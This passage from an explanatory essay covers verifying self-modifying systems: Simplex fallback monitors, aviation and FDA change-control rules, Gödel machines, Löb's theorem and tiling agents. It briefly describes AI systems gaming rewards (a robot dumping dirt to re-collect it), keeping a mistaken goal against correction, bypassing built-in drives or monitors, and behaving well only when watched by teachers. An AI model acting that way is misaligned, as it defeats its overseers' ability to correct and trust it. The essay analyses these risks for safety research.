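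The calculation assumes that the output is proportional to b and that the noise follows the assumed distribution. If the true response flattens out above b = 2, as it might when a wing begins to stall, the prediction at b = 3 would be wrong even though, after 400 measurements at b = 1, the monitor would give a variance there of only about 0.02. A low variance also does not indicate whether the correction is safe for the aircraft, which depends on the rest of the controller and on how the pilot reacts.

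### Switching to a simpler controller

A monitor is useful only if there is a backup to switch to. In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple, verified one stands by. A small program checks the aircraft's state at regular intervals and switches to the simple controller while it can still recover the aircraft.

The one-number aircraft with a = 1 can recover only while x is below 1. Suppose the program checks x every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the complex controller pushes as hard as it can in the wrong direction (u = 1) until the next check, and x grows from x₀ to (x₀ + 1)e^0.1 − 1. To keep this below 1, the program must switch once x₀ reaches about 0.81. If it checks only every half second, it must switch at about 0.21, and the complex controller will rarely be in control.

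The only thing this calculation assumes about the complex controller is that its output stays between −1 and 1. The result would still hold if engineers replaced that controller or let it rewrite itself. But the result does require a correct model of the aircraft. If damage raises a from 1 to 2, recovery is possible only below 0.5, so switching at 0.81 is too late. Damage is also the main reason for having an adaptive controller, and the simple controller may be unable to fly a damaged aircraft at all.

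The X-15-3 had a crude version of this arrangement. Adams could disengage the MH-96, but nothing disengaged it automatically, and he had just come out of a spin. Flying without it was not safe in general either. NASA had required the system to be very reliable because a pilot was unlikely to survive re-entry from high altitude without it.

### Aviation rules

Aviation authorities traditionally approve a fixed design. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning Systems* (Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues) starts from the requirement that an adaptive controller must be proven highly safe and reliable before anyone uses it where lives depend on it. NASA's review of the obstacles found that applicants lacked a certification plan or process guide to follow, tools for showing that a learning algorithm is stable and settles quickly enough,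 and agreed measures of how well it performs when something has gone wrong. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) addresses large-aeroplane controllers that learn in flight by trial and error.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is building its rules in stages. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers Level 1 applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, which work alongside them. The levels describe how people and machines share the work, not whether the machine keeps learning, so a system at either level could in principle be frozen or adaptive.

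EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on the concept paper. The agency then put a first proposal, with general technical guidance, out for consultation. Avionics and Testing Innovations reported that it planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The agency's roadmap for 2024 to 2027, which Waller presented in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also includes a third issue of the concept paper and an extension of its technical scope. A manufacturer that wants approval for a controller that learns in flight therefore has to work with a framework that is still being developed.

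### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for a milder kind of change. A company that sells diagnostic software may want to retrain it regularly, and applying again for every significant update would be slow. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the company describes its intended changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without seeking authorisation for each one, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains.

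The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the December version differed little from the draft, except that its scope was widened to include artificial intelligence other than machine learning.

A predetermined change control plan describes the planned modifications, gives the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*). The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

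An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A company sells software that flags possible bleeding on CT scans of the head. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from additional makes of scanner. The protocol requires a test on 500 scans that show bleeding, none of them used in training, with radiologists supplying the right answers. The company may release a new version only if it can be 95 per cent confident that the version detects more than 90 per cent of cases. (A full protocol would also limit false alarms.)

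Suppose a retrained version detects 465 of the 500, or 93 per cent. The lower confidence limit is about 91 per cent, so it passes. But if 450 scans came from the old scanners and 50 from a new one, the version might have detected 425 of the first group (94 per cent) and only 40 of the second (80 per cent). The impact assessment should identify this risk, and the protocol should address it by setting a separate requirement for each make of scanner.

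Repeated use weakens the protocol as a safeguard. A version whose true detection rate is exactly 90 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions, each on a fresh set of scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or tighten the threshold with each further attempt.

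The gate is also incomplete by design, because it can block a good version. A version that detects skull fractures might be an excellent product, but it falls outside the plan, so the company would have to apply again. FDA reviewers judge the purpose and the list of changes once, at the start, and after that the company runs the tests itself.

### Changes that nobody can list

For a general system, the list of permitted changes is the hardest part of such a plan to write. A developer who retrains a language model cannot predict which new abilities it will have, so the protocol will contain no tests for some of them. The developer could ask the regulator to approve any change that passes the protocol, but accepting a change would then depend entirely on tests written before anyone knew what they had to detect. Or the developer could keep the list narrow and apply again for everything else,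 which would mean a new review for most of the updates that matter. AI laboratories face a similar choice of tests when they decide whether to release a new model.

A Lyapunov proof for a general assistant would require equations for how its actions affect the world and a reference model of what it should do, and nobody has either. The proof also depends on the learning rule staying fixed. In the example above, flipping the sign of the learning rule from θ̇ = ex to θ̇ = −ex turns V̇ into −e² − 2edx, which can be positive, so the guarantee no longer holds. A system that can rewrite its learning rule would need a new proof for each rewrite.

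The fallback places the fewest requirements on the system's internals, as long as the system cannot alter the monitor or the switch. But it needs a known boundary within which recovery is still possible. An aircraft in a dive has such a boundary, at least in principle, and engineers can estimate it from the physics. If a software agent has deleted the only copy of a file or published somebody's password, switching to an older version of the agent does not undo the damage. The monitor would have to recognise such actions before the agent takes them, which requires a description of harm that covers whatever the system later learns to do.

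## The Gödel machine: a program that must prove each rewrite useful

A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including its learning rule, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. An adaptive flight controller, by contrast, changes its parameters under a fixed learning rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

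### Two programs and a set of axioms

The software consists of two programs that run side by side. The *problem solver* interacts with the environment and can be any program, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from rewards. The *proof searcher* looks for improvements. Each candidate is a program called *switchprog*, which would overwrite some or all of the software, possibly including the proof searcher.

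The searcher derives its proofs from axioms that the designers write into the initial code. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, these describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of the memory
- the initial software
- the rewards and costs of inputs, outputs and computing steps
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it responds
- the utility function u, which the machine has to maximise.

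The software therefore contains a complete description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this is not circular, since a program can print its own code.

A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, r(t) the reward at step t, and T the last step of the machine's lifetime. Every computing step uses up part of that lifetime, so u also accounts for the time spent searching for proofs.

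### The target theorem

Before the machine may run a switchprog, the searcher must prove a *target theorem* about some moment t₁ in the near future:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs the switchprog. If it is 0, the machine keeps its present software and continues working and looking for other rewrites. Before it switches, the machine must prove that switching now yields more expected utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version, in which the machine need only prove that switching yields at least as much expected utility.

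Suppose the machine earns 1 unit of reward each time it presses a lever, and its present routine needs ten steps per press. About five million steps into the run, the searcher tries a *proof technique*, a short program that generates proofs. The technique writes a new routine that needs only five steps per press and stores it as the switchprog. It then builds a proof. One instruction adds an axiom, such as how many steps a hardware operation takes. Another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. A third reads part of the memory and adds the contents as a theorem, so the technique need not derive them from five million steps of history. The technique can add lines only through such instructions, so every line follows from the axioms and the observations.

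At step 5,008,000 the technique proves the target theorem for t₁ = 5,010,000. An instruction called *check()* confirms that the proof's last line has the right form and that enough time remains before t₁. It then sets the switchbit to 1, waits until the clock passes t₁ and starts the switchprog, which overwrites the old routine. If the proof had arrived too late, check() would have done nothing, because the theorem applies only to t₁.

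### In what sense the switch is optimal

A program that accepts every improvement it finds can get stuck, because a modest improvement may rule out a larger one. Schmidhuber claims that a Gödel machine avoids this because the right-hand side of the target theorem includes whatever the searcher would find if the machine waited.

Suppose the lever machine has a million steps left at t₁. If it waits, its searcher will take another 100,000 steps to find a routine that needs only four steps per press. The machine could switch to the five-step routine now and keep its searcher, which would find the four-step routine just as soon. Or it could adopt a switchprog that installs the five-step routine and deletes the searcher.

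| Choice at t₁ | Reward in the first 100,000 steps | Reward in the next 900,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old routine and wait | 10,000 | 225,000 | 235,000 |
| Switch and delete the searcher | 20,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Switch and keep the searcher | 20,000 | 225,000 | 245,000 |

Deleting the searcher would double the machine's earnings at once, but the target theorem for that rewrite is false, because 200,000 is less than 235,000. The theorem for the third choice is true, and the machine can prove it without calculating either total, by showing that the new routine earns more at first and leaves the later search unaffected. If the rewrite altered the searcher itself, the machine would have to reason about what the new searcher's proofs would lead it to do, and Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, limits that reasoning.

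Schmidhuber calls a proved switch "globally optimal" in the narrow sense that it is better than waiting for the alternatives the present searcher would produce. The comparison excludes programs that this searcher would never find. The theorem also sets no deadline for the first rewrite, and a machine that never changes satisfies it trivially.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent (free of contradiction). Consistency is enough for simple, purely mathematical axioms, but not for axioms about the world. "The lever never breaks" may be false even though it is consistent with the other axioms. A proof that a switch is optimal guarantees that it is only if the axioms are true.

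### Finding the first proof

The initial searcher gives shorter proof techniques a larger share of the computing time. If techniques are written in a language with ten instructions, a technique of n instructions has a weight of 10⁻ⁿ. The searcher works in phases, and in phase i it runs each technique for 2ⁱ times its weight in steps, if that is at least one step. In phase 10, a technique with one instruction gets about 102 steps, and one with three instructions gets a single step.

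Schmidhuber proves that this method is slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor. The factor depends on the technique, not on the difficulty of the proof, but it can be enormous. If the shortest successful technique has 100 instructions, the search could take on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ steps before it runs that technique.

Schmidhuber criticises earlier universal search methods for slowdowns of this kind, which he puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He argues that a Gödel machine, unlike those methods, can change its search procedure to make it faster. But its initial, slow search procedure has to find the first speed-up. This raises the practical question that ends the paper: which useful theorems should the designers add as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch?

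### A mistaken goal with a correct proof

The Gödel machine verifies each change by proof from its axioms. If the axioms are true, it never accepts a change that lowers expected utility. However, it cannot validate the axioms or the utility function.

In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are "11". Suppose a dirt sensor in the robot vacuum cleaner sets those bits to "11" each time the robot picks something up. The searcher might then find a correct proof that dumping the dirt and collecting it again would increase u.

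Schmidhuber also considers whether the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises huge rewards. He replies that it would first have to prove the replacement useful under the present function. This requirement also protects any mistakes in the original function. If the designers noticed the dumping and offered a corrected function, the machine would normally be unable to prove that adopting it would increase u as originally defined.

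Schmidhuber later raised this objection with Steunebrink and Thórisson in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They doubt the safety of systems that try to prove their modifications correct for the indefinite future. Such a system, they write, might optimise itself perfectly towards a flawed utility function.

False axioms about the environment can do lasting damage. Schmidhuber notes that where the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If that action is pulling a lever, and the axioms wrongly imply that the lever will always work, the machine could prove that it should keep only the lever-pulling routine. If the lever then broke, the machine would have no proof searcher left to find a better routine.

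An axiom that makes a definite prediction can also contradict what the machine observes. The machine can add observations to its proofs as theorems, so it could end up with both "the input at step 100 is 1" and "the input at step 100 is 0". In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove that any rewrite was useful. Schmidhuber recommends probabilistic predictions partly for this reason, since an unlikely observation does not contradict an axiom that gave it a low probability.

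### Axioms for an environment that the machine must learn

If the designers don't know how the environment behaves, they can give the machine a set M of probability distributions that contains the true one. M can include every computable distribution or be so narrow that the environment is fully predictable.

Suppose that a button pays out half the time and that a lever pays out with some unknown probability q. The machine has pressed the lever 100 times and received 90 rewards. If the axioms say only that q lies between 0 and 1, the machine cannot prove that the lever is better, because a lever with q = 0.4 could produce the same record by extraordinary luck. The designers must also say how likely each value of q was before the first press. If they treat all values as equally likely, and the presses as independent, the expected chance of a reward on the next press is

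(90 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 0.89,

and a proof that the lever is the better choice for the next press becomes easy.

So a Gödel machine can learn from experience and still act only on proofs. Each proof combines the machine's observations with axioms that set in advance how strongly each observation should count. But the proof depends on the initial probabilities and on the assumption that the presses are independent. If the lever held exactly 90 rewards and is now empty, the proof is still valid, but the machine will press the lever and get no reward.

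For general environments, Schmidhuber suggests the Speed Prior, which gives a low probability to environments that are hard to compute. He says this allows a computable strategy for near-optimal prediction, but the prior is still an assumption about the world. Broadening the set M makes it more likely to contain the real environment but reduces what the machine can prove. The designers choose the starting probabilities whether M is broad or narrow, and the machine cannot check that choice from outside its own axioms.

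### Useful rewrites that the machine cannot prove

Even with true axioms, the machine will miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind can express true statements it cannot prove, and some of these may be target theorems. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for certain environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem.

He considers this less serious than it sounds. Many impossibility results concern infinitely many cases, but a machine with a limited life will meet only finitely many. Suppose one of its routines writes even numbers as the sum of two primes and includes a slow safeguard for numbers that cannot be written this way. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists above 2, but nobody has proved it. To remove the safeguard, the machine would need a proof only for the numbers it could meet in its lifetime.

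Time is the more common obstacle, because a proof that exists may take too long to find. Engineers routinely adopt changes they cannot prove useful by trying them out, although Schmidhuber argues that humans "cannot do much either" when a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness. He had himself built learning programs that tried out unproven changes. Their *success-story algorithm* undid any self-modification that had not led to faster rewards over the program's life so far. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because it could reject a bad change before making it.

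### Steps towards an implementation

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to build a Gödel machine. He and Schmidhuber published *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* in 2011, and he described the state of the work in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

Steunebrink had written Sleight, a virtual machine whose programs can inspect and change their own code and variables while they run. It breaks its work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two, which gives a program about 50 million opportunities a second to examine itself. Earlier systems of this type were based on the idea of an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below. He objected that the rules of such a machine would have no foundation or be circular. Sleight needs only one interpreter and a stack of saved states, so its rules are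 simple enough to write down.

Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved. He was still working on how to describe the rules of the virtual machine inside a program running on it. The searcher would need this description for its hardware axioms. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle and did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself.

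He also doubted that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait. He expected people would have to raise such systems, testing and correcting them regularly, and he was working on a second project, AERA, that took this approach.

### Small changes tested by experience

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) give up on proving changes in advance. They observe that most research takes a candidate modification as given and studies whether the system can prove it beneficial, leaving out where good candidates come from. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, a grant summary published by Kumar (2016), adds two objections: proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world, and Löb's theorem causes proof-based systems to lose trust in their successors.

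An *experience-based AI* stores what it learns in very small pieces called granules. A granule might predict what follows a lever press, or suggest an action that would achieve a desired result. The system adds granules tentatively, rates them by how well they work, gives the successful ones more influence, and deletes those that fail. Each change is small and reversible, and the system does not reason about a change before making it.

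In his slides *About Understanding and Values*, Steunebrink keeps the controller, which combines knowledge and goals to choose actions, out of reach of self-modification. People can update the system's requirements while it runs, so a mistaken goal need not be permanent. According to the 2016 paper, however, careful programming cannot stop a system from bypassing its built-in drives by altering its own hardware. The researchers want to test whether the system understands its constraints and has come to value them.

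This arrangement moves much of the validation from the designers to the teachers, who would put the system through a curriculum and test it under pressure before letting it proceed. Steunebrink suggests laws about who may teach such systems.

He argues that they would improve themselves, assuming a world that has exploitable regularities and is "not too deceptive and adversarial". He acknowledges that how well the system eventually behaves depends on the requirements people impose and on what it experiences. A granule that fails once in a million uses could receive good ratings for a long time, and deleting it afterwards would not undo the harm. The tests could also miss a system that behaves well only with its teachers.

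The 2016 paper presents AERA as a proof of concept. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues described the system in a 2013 technical report, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, and OpenAERA's *Publications* page lists related research up to 2023. AERA shows that programmers can build a system of this kind, but it is a much larger task to show that teachers can give it stable values, and Steunebrink was still developing the teaching and testing methods in 2016.

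### The position in 2026

Nobody appears to have built a working Gödel machine as of October 2026. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) calls the design theoretical and reports that practical systems based on language models replace its proofs with empirical evaluation. Theorists still use it as a reference point. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) connects it to self-improvement in language models, but the optimality guarantee there still covers only changes with a certified proof. Better theorem provers would shorten the search for such proofs, but designers would still need true axioms about the environment and a utility function worth maximising.

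In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) still require a certificate for each change but accept statistical evidence instead of proof. They limit the total risk of wrongly accepting a change across the whole sequence of modifications. A developer could allow a 2.5 per cent risk for the first change, 1.25 per cent for the second, and halve the risk for each later one, so that the total never reaches 5 per cent. The certificate covers improvement on a chosen evaluation objective, and they tested the method only in numerical and synthetic experiments.

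Schmidhuber has also moved towards measured results. He co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026), which presents self-editing coding agents as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. These agents select their rewrites by benchmark results rather than proofs.

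## Tiling agents: can a reasoner trust a successor as strong as itself?

A Gödel machine that rewrites its own proof searcher has to decide whether to trust the new one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) isolated this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor built on the same principles, which could approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks the most direct way of formalising this, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

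### Approving a successor without foreseeing its actions

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Suppose that the system takes an action only after proving it safe. It could check an update action by action only if it could list everything the update would do. It can't make that list when the update can solve problems that the present version cannot, which is when an update is most useful.

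Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are more intelligent than it is. The agent has to reason about them abstractly, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in this position. They could not predict its moves against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe that it would try to win.

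The operating system could use a similar argument. The update takes an action only if it has proved the action safe, and whatever it proves is true, so every action it takes is safe. The problem is the second premise, that whatever the update proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in T is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. "T has a proof of p" is therefore a statement about lists of symbols, and any theory that includes basic arithmetic can express it. Logicians write this statement as □p.

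Anyone who trusts a proof system T accepts □p → p ("if T proves p, then p") for every statement p. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □p → p only if it can also prove p. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, this means a proof system can establish its own reliability about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. The forum post *Open technical problem* compares Löb's theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy: if people believe that believing the prophecy would make it come true, they will believe it.

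The derivation uses three facts about T:

- **Fact 1.** If T proves p, then T proves □p, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can carry out.
- **Fact 2.** T proves that if □(p → q) and □p, then □q, because anyone with both proofs can join them.
- **Fact 3.** T proves □p → □□p, which is Fact 1 stated inside T.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any sentence p, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then p", written □L → p.

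Now assume that T proves □p → p, and reason inside T:

1. Suppose □L. By Fact 3, □□L.
2. T proves L → (□L → p), because of how L was constructed. With Facts 1 and 2, □L and □□L then give □p.
3. By the assumption, □p gives p.
4. Steps 1 to 3 derive p from □L, so T proves □L → p. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By Fact 1, T proves □L.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give a proof of p.

Let p be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

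*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like L, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem. An agent that reasons by ordinary mathematical proof has fewer ways to avoid it, because the three facts follow from what a proof is.

### How the theorem blocks approval

Let S(b) mean that action b is safe. The update takes b only if T proves S(b). To conclude that all the update's actions are safe, the present version must prove □S(b) → S(b) in T for every b, meaning that b is safe if T proves it is. If T proved all of these, then by Löb's theorem it would prove S(b) for every b, including "overwrite the protected file". But T's axioms also imply that this action is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the system cannot approve the update by this argument,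 even though the update uses the same theory and rule as the system.

The obstacle arises only for proofs the present version has not seen. If the update supplies a proof of S(b), the present version can check it and conclude S(b) without trusting T in general.

Proving a claim for each case does not always prove it for all cases. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) describes a hypothetical algorithm that takes any number n and produces twin primes (primes that differ by 2) above n, with a proof that its answer is right. Arithmetic might prove that every output of the algorithm is a valid proof and still fail to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, because here too it lacks the step from "provable" to "true".

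### A ladder of theories

One way around the obstacle is to give each version a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the statement "if T₀ proves p, then p" for every p, and let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way. Löb's theorem does not prevent T₂ from proving "if T₁ proves p, then p" for every p, because T₁ and T₂ are different theories.

An operating system that uses T₃ can approve an update that uses T₂, and so on down to T₀. The version that uses T₀ cannot approve any update by this method. Designers who start at T₁₀₀₀ get a thousand updates, but each version can prove less than the one before. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 forum post, the underlying problem is roughly that mathematical systems can prove only weaker systems sound.

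Designers can avoid the descent by freezing the part of the system that approves changes, but then the system can never improve how it judges updates. In Fallenstein and Kumar's simplest design, an update needs a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a text comparison confirms that it either leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged or removes it. Verifiers then have to establish only once that the proof checker is sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The paper's other solution gives the machine a concept of what it may assert, so that it does not have to reason about truth.

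### One rule for every version

*Parametric polymorphism* is an attempt to keep a single approval rule for all versions. Each version must prove its successor safe for an unspecified rung t of the ladder, so no version has to specify its own rung. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a variant, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program for building and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL).

Fallenstein and Kumar worked with a copy of HOL inside HOL, called inner HOL, whose formulas are data that outer HOL can reason about. Earlier work had proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models, which are the interpretations that satisfy its axioms. They wrote about 1,800 lines of code that take a formula, construct a model in which the inner formula has the same meaning as the outer one, and prove that the two match. The result is a theorem of outer HOL with the form "if inner HOL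 proves p, then p". The method works even when p is false, and the theorem then implies that inner HOL cannot prove p.

Löb's theorem permits this because outer HOL uses an extra assumption. The model needs a set larger than any that HOL can prove to exist, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an uncountable infinity too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Inner HOL does not have this assumption, so one cardinal lets outer HOL trust inner HOL but does not let inner HOL trust a further copy of HOL.

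Let A(t) mean that there are t such infinities, one inside another. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The operating system installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t, A(t) implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar proved that if such a proof exists, then A(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

Suppose verifiers want the first version to be safe for three updates. They check its code directly up to the first replacement. After that, they need Safe(2, v) for every v it might install, which follows from the theorem if A(3) is true. The proof about v can use the same theorem with the numbers one lower. Each replacement weakens the assumption by one step, but it also leaves one fewer update to cover. Because t is a variable, every version can require the same kind of proof from the next.

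For unlimited updates, verifiers must assume A(t) for every t. If a Mahlo cardinal (a still larger infinity) exists, all these assumptions are true in some model, but mathematicians cannot prove from the usual axioms of set theory that one exists. In practice, these assumptions may be the least worrying part of φ, since a wrong axiom about the disk controller seems more likely to make the user lose the file. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system to future work.

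*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) has since measured more precisely how much extra strength the outer logic needs. It formalises a simpler version of HOL in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. When the inner logic has no axiom of infinity, the paper proves it consistent with no extra assumption, using a model with a single individual. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because the inner logic is too weak to express arithmetic.

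Once they added an axiom of infinity, they needed a stronger outer logic. But their model uses only sets within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers, where a power-set step forms the set of all subsets. This assumes much less than an inaccessible cardinal, which Fallenstein and Kumar had acknowledged was more than they needed. Each system still needs a stronger one above it, but the increase in strength is smaller. Consistent axioms are also not enough for the operating system, as they were not for the Gödel machine.

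The theorem prover Milawa can already replace its own proof checker. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, it accepts a new checker if it receives a proof that the old one could also have proved everything the new one can. Milawa avoids the obstacle because this condition concerns only what the checkers can prove, not whether those results are true. That is enough for a theorem prover whose specification is to accept only theorems of its original logic. For the operating system, such a proof would show only that the update is as trustworthy as the present version. The file could still be lost if T proves something false about safety.

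### Probabilities instead of proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a form of probabilistic reflection in which an agent can be certain of its own probabilities to within any nonzero margin, but not exactly.

Let the sentence G be "the agent assigns G a probability below 1". If the agent assigned G a probability of 0.9, it could be certain that the figure was below 1. It would then be certain of G, so it would have to assign G a probability of 1 from the start. But being certain of G makes it certain that its probability for G is below 1, which is false. It can correctly be certain that the figure is above 0.999, or above 0.999999, but however close the bound is to 1, it remains wrongly certain that the figure is below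 1. Demski and colleagues also note that the system is not computationally feasible.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, and revises them as the computation continues. It is computable in principle, and is designed so that no betting strategy of limited complexity can exploit its probabilities indefinitely. It also handles some of the self-reference that causes trouble for proofs. However, its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an agent may have to approve a successor before they improve.

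*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers it plausible that a program that estimates quantities from arguments weaker than proofs could trust itself in a limited sense. If the program learned that a good argument for a large value of X existed, it could raise its estimate of X before seeing the argument. It could also withdraw the estimate later, unlike a proof system, which cannot withdraw a theorem.

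Demski and colleagues extend the tiling question to agents that maximise expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face.

Suppose a robot can rewire itself today so that it always stops when an alarm sounds tomorrow, and it expects this to be worth 8. If it leaves the choice open, it will pick the best response tomorrow, which is worth at least as much as stopping, so rewiring appears to gain nothing. But the robot has to recognise this today, without knowing what it will choose. If it expects its future choice to be worth only 7, it will rewire itself.

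The theorem therefore assumes that the robot never underestimates its future choices in this way. Demski and colleagues consider this assumption a weakness and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax it. If the agent's estimate can be too low by ε, the agent may prefer a self-modification over staying as it is, but by at most ε. In the robot's case, ε is 1. The preference disappears only if the agent learns to reduce the error to zero for every modification it could make.

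The theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation and triggers no further self-modifications, and that utility depends only on outward behaviour, not on how the agent computes it. The last assumption leaves out an obvious reason for self-improvement, reaching the same decision with less computation. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches.

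An agent that tiles would preserve a mistaken goal, as a Gödel machine would. Demski and colleagues treat the choice of goals as a separate question of trust, in which people ask whether they would have reason to wish an AI system had decided differently.

### A certificate for each change

Engineers could avoid the question of trust by requiring the system to supply a proof that each update it proposes is safe. A separate checker then verifies the proof line by line. The checker does not need to understand how the system found the proof, so it can be far less intelligent than the system. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes this approach worth revisiting for programs that can inspect and modify themselves. If each modification comes with a proof, engineers can prove properties of the system even though the meaning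 of its code can change while it runs.

This works as long as the checker stays fixed. People decide to trust its theory T, so nobody has to prove T sound within T. If an update replaces the checker, somebody must show that the new one accepts only proofs whose conclusions are true, and the obstacle returns unless they use a stronger theory or a narrower requirement like Milawa's. The certificate must also cover everything the update can do before the next check, including attempts to bypass the checker. Checking every action separately would make each certificate smaller, but the checker would have to keep pace with the system.

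In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021), Kristen Carlson proposes using interactive proofs when one party has much less computing power than the other. The weaker party, the verifier, questions the stronger party, the prover, and uses random choices to catch false claims.

A colour-blind person can use the same idea to test a friend's claim that two socks have different colours. She hides the socks behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the friend whether she swapped them. If the socks are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. She can therefore test the claim without being able to see the difference herself.

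Carlson proposes using such protocols between successive generations of AI, and gives 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as an example of how small the chance of successful deception could be. She suggests representing the axioms and rules of an AI's behaviour-control system as prime numbers, so that verifiers can use protocols from number theory. She acknowledges that other properties would need other representations.

The coin toss must stay hidden from the prover, and the verifier must be able to state the claim exactly. The sock test works because there is a known protocol for checking the claim "these socks differ." The claim "this program never overwrites the file" can be made equally precise, but no protocol can settle it for every program, because the general problem is undecidable. The prover could instead claim to have a proof of the property in T, and the verifier could spot-check that proof. The 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would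 then be the risk of accepting a false claim about the proof, and would not cover false axioms or a mistaken requirement.

### Whether real systems meet the obstacle

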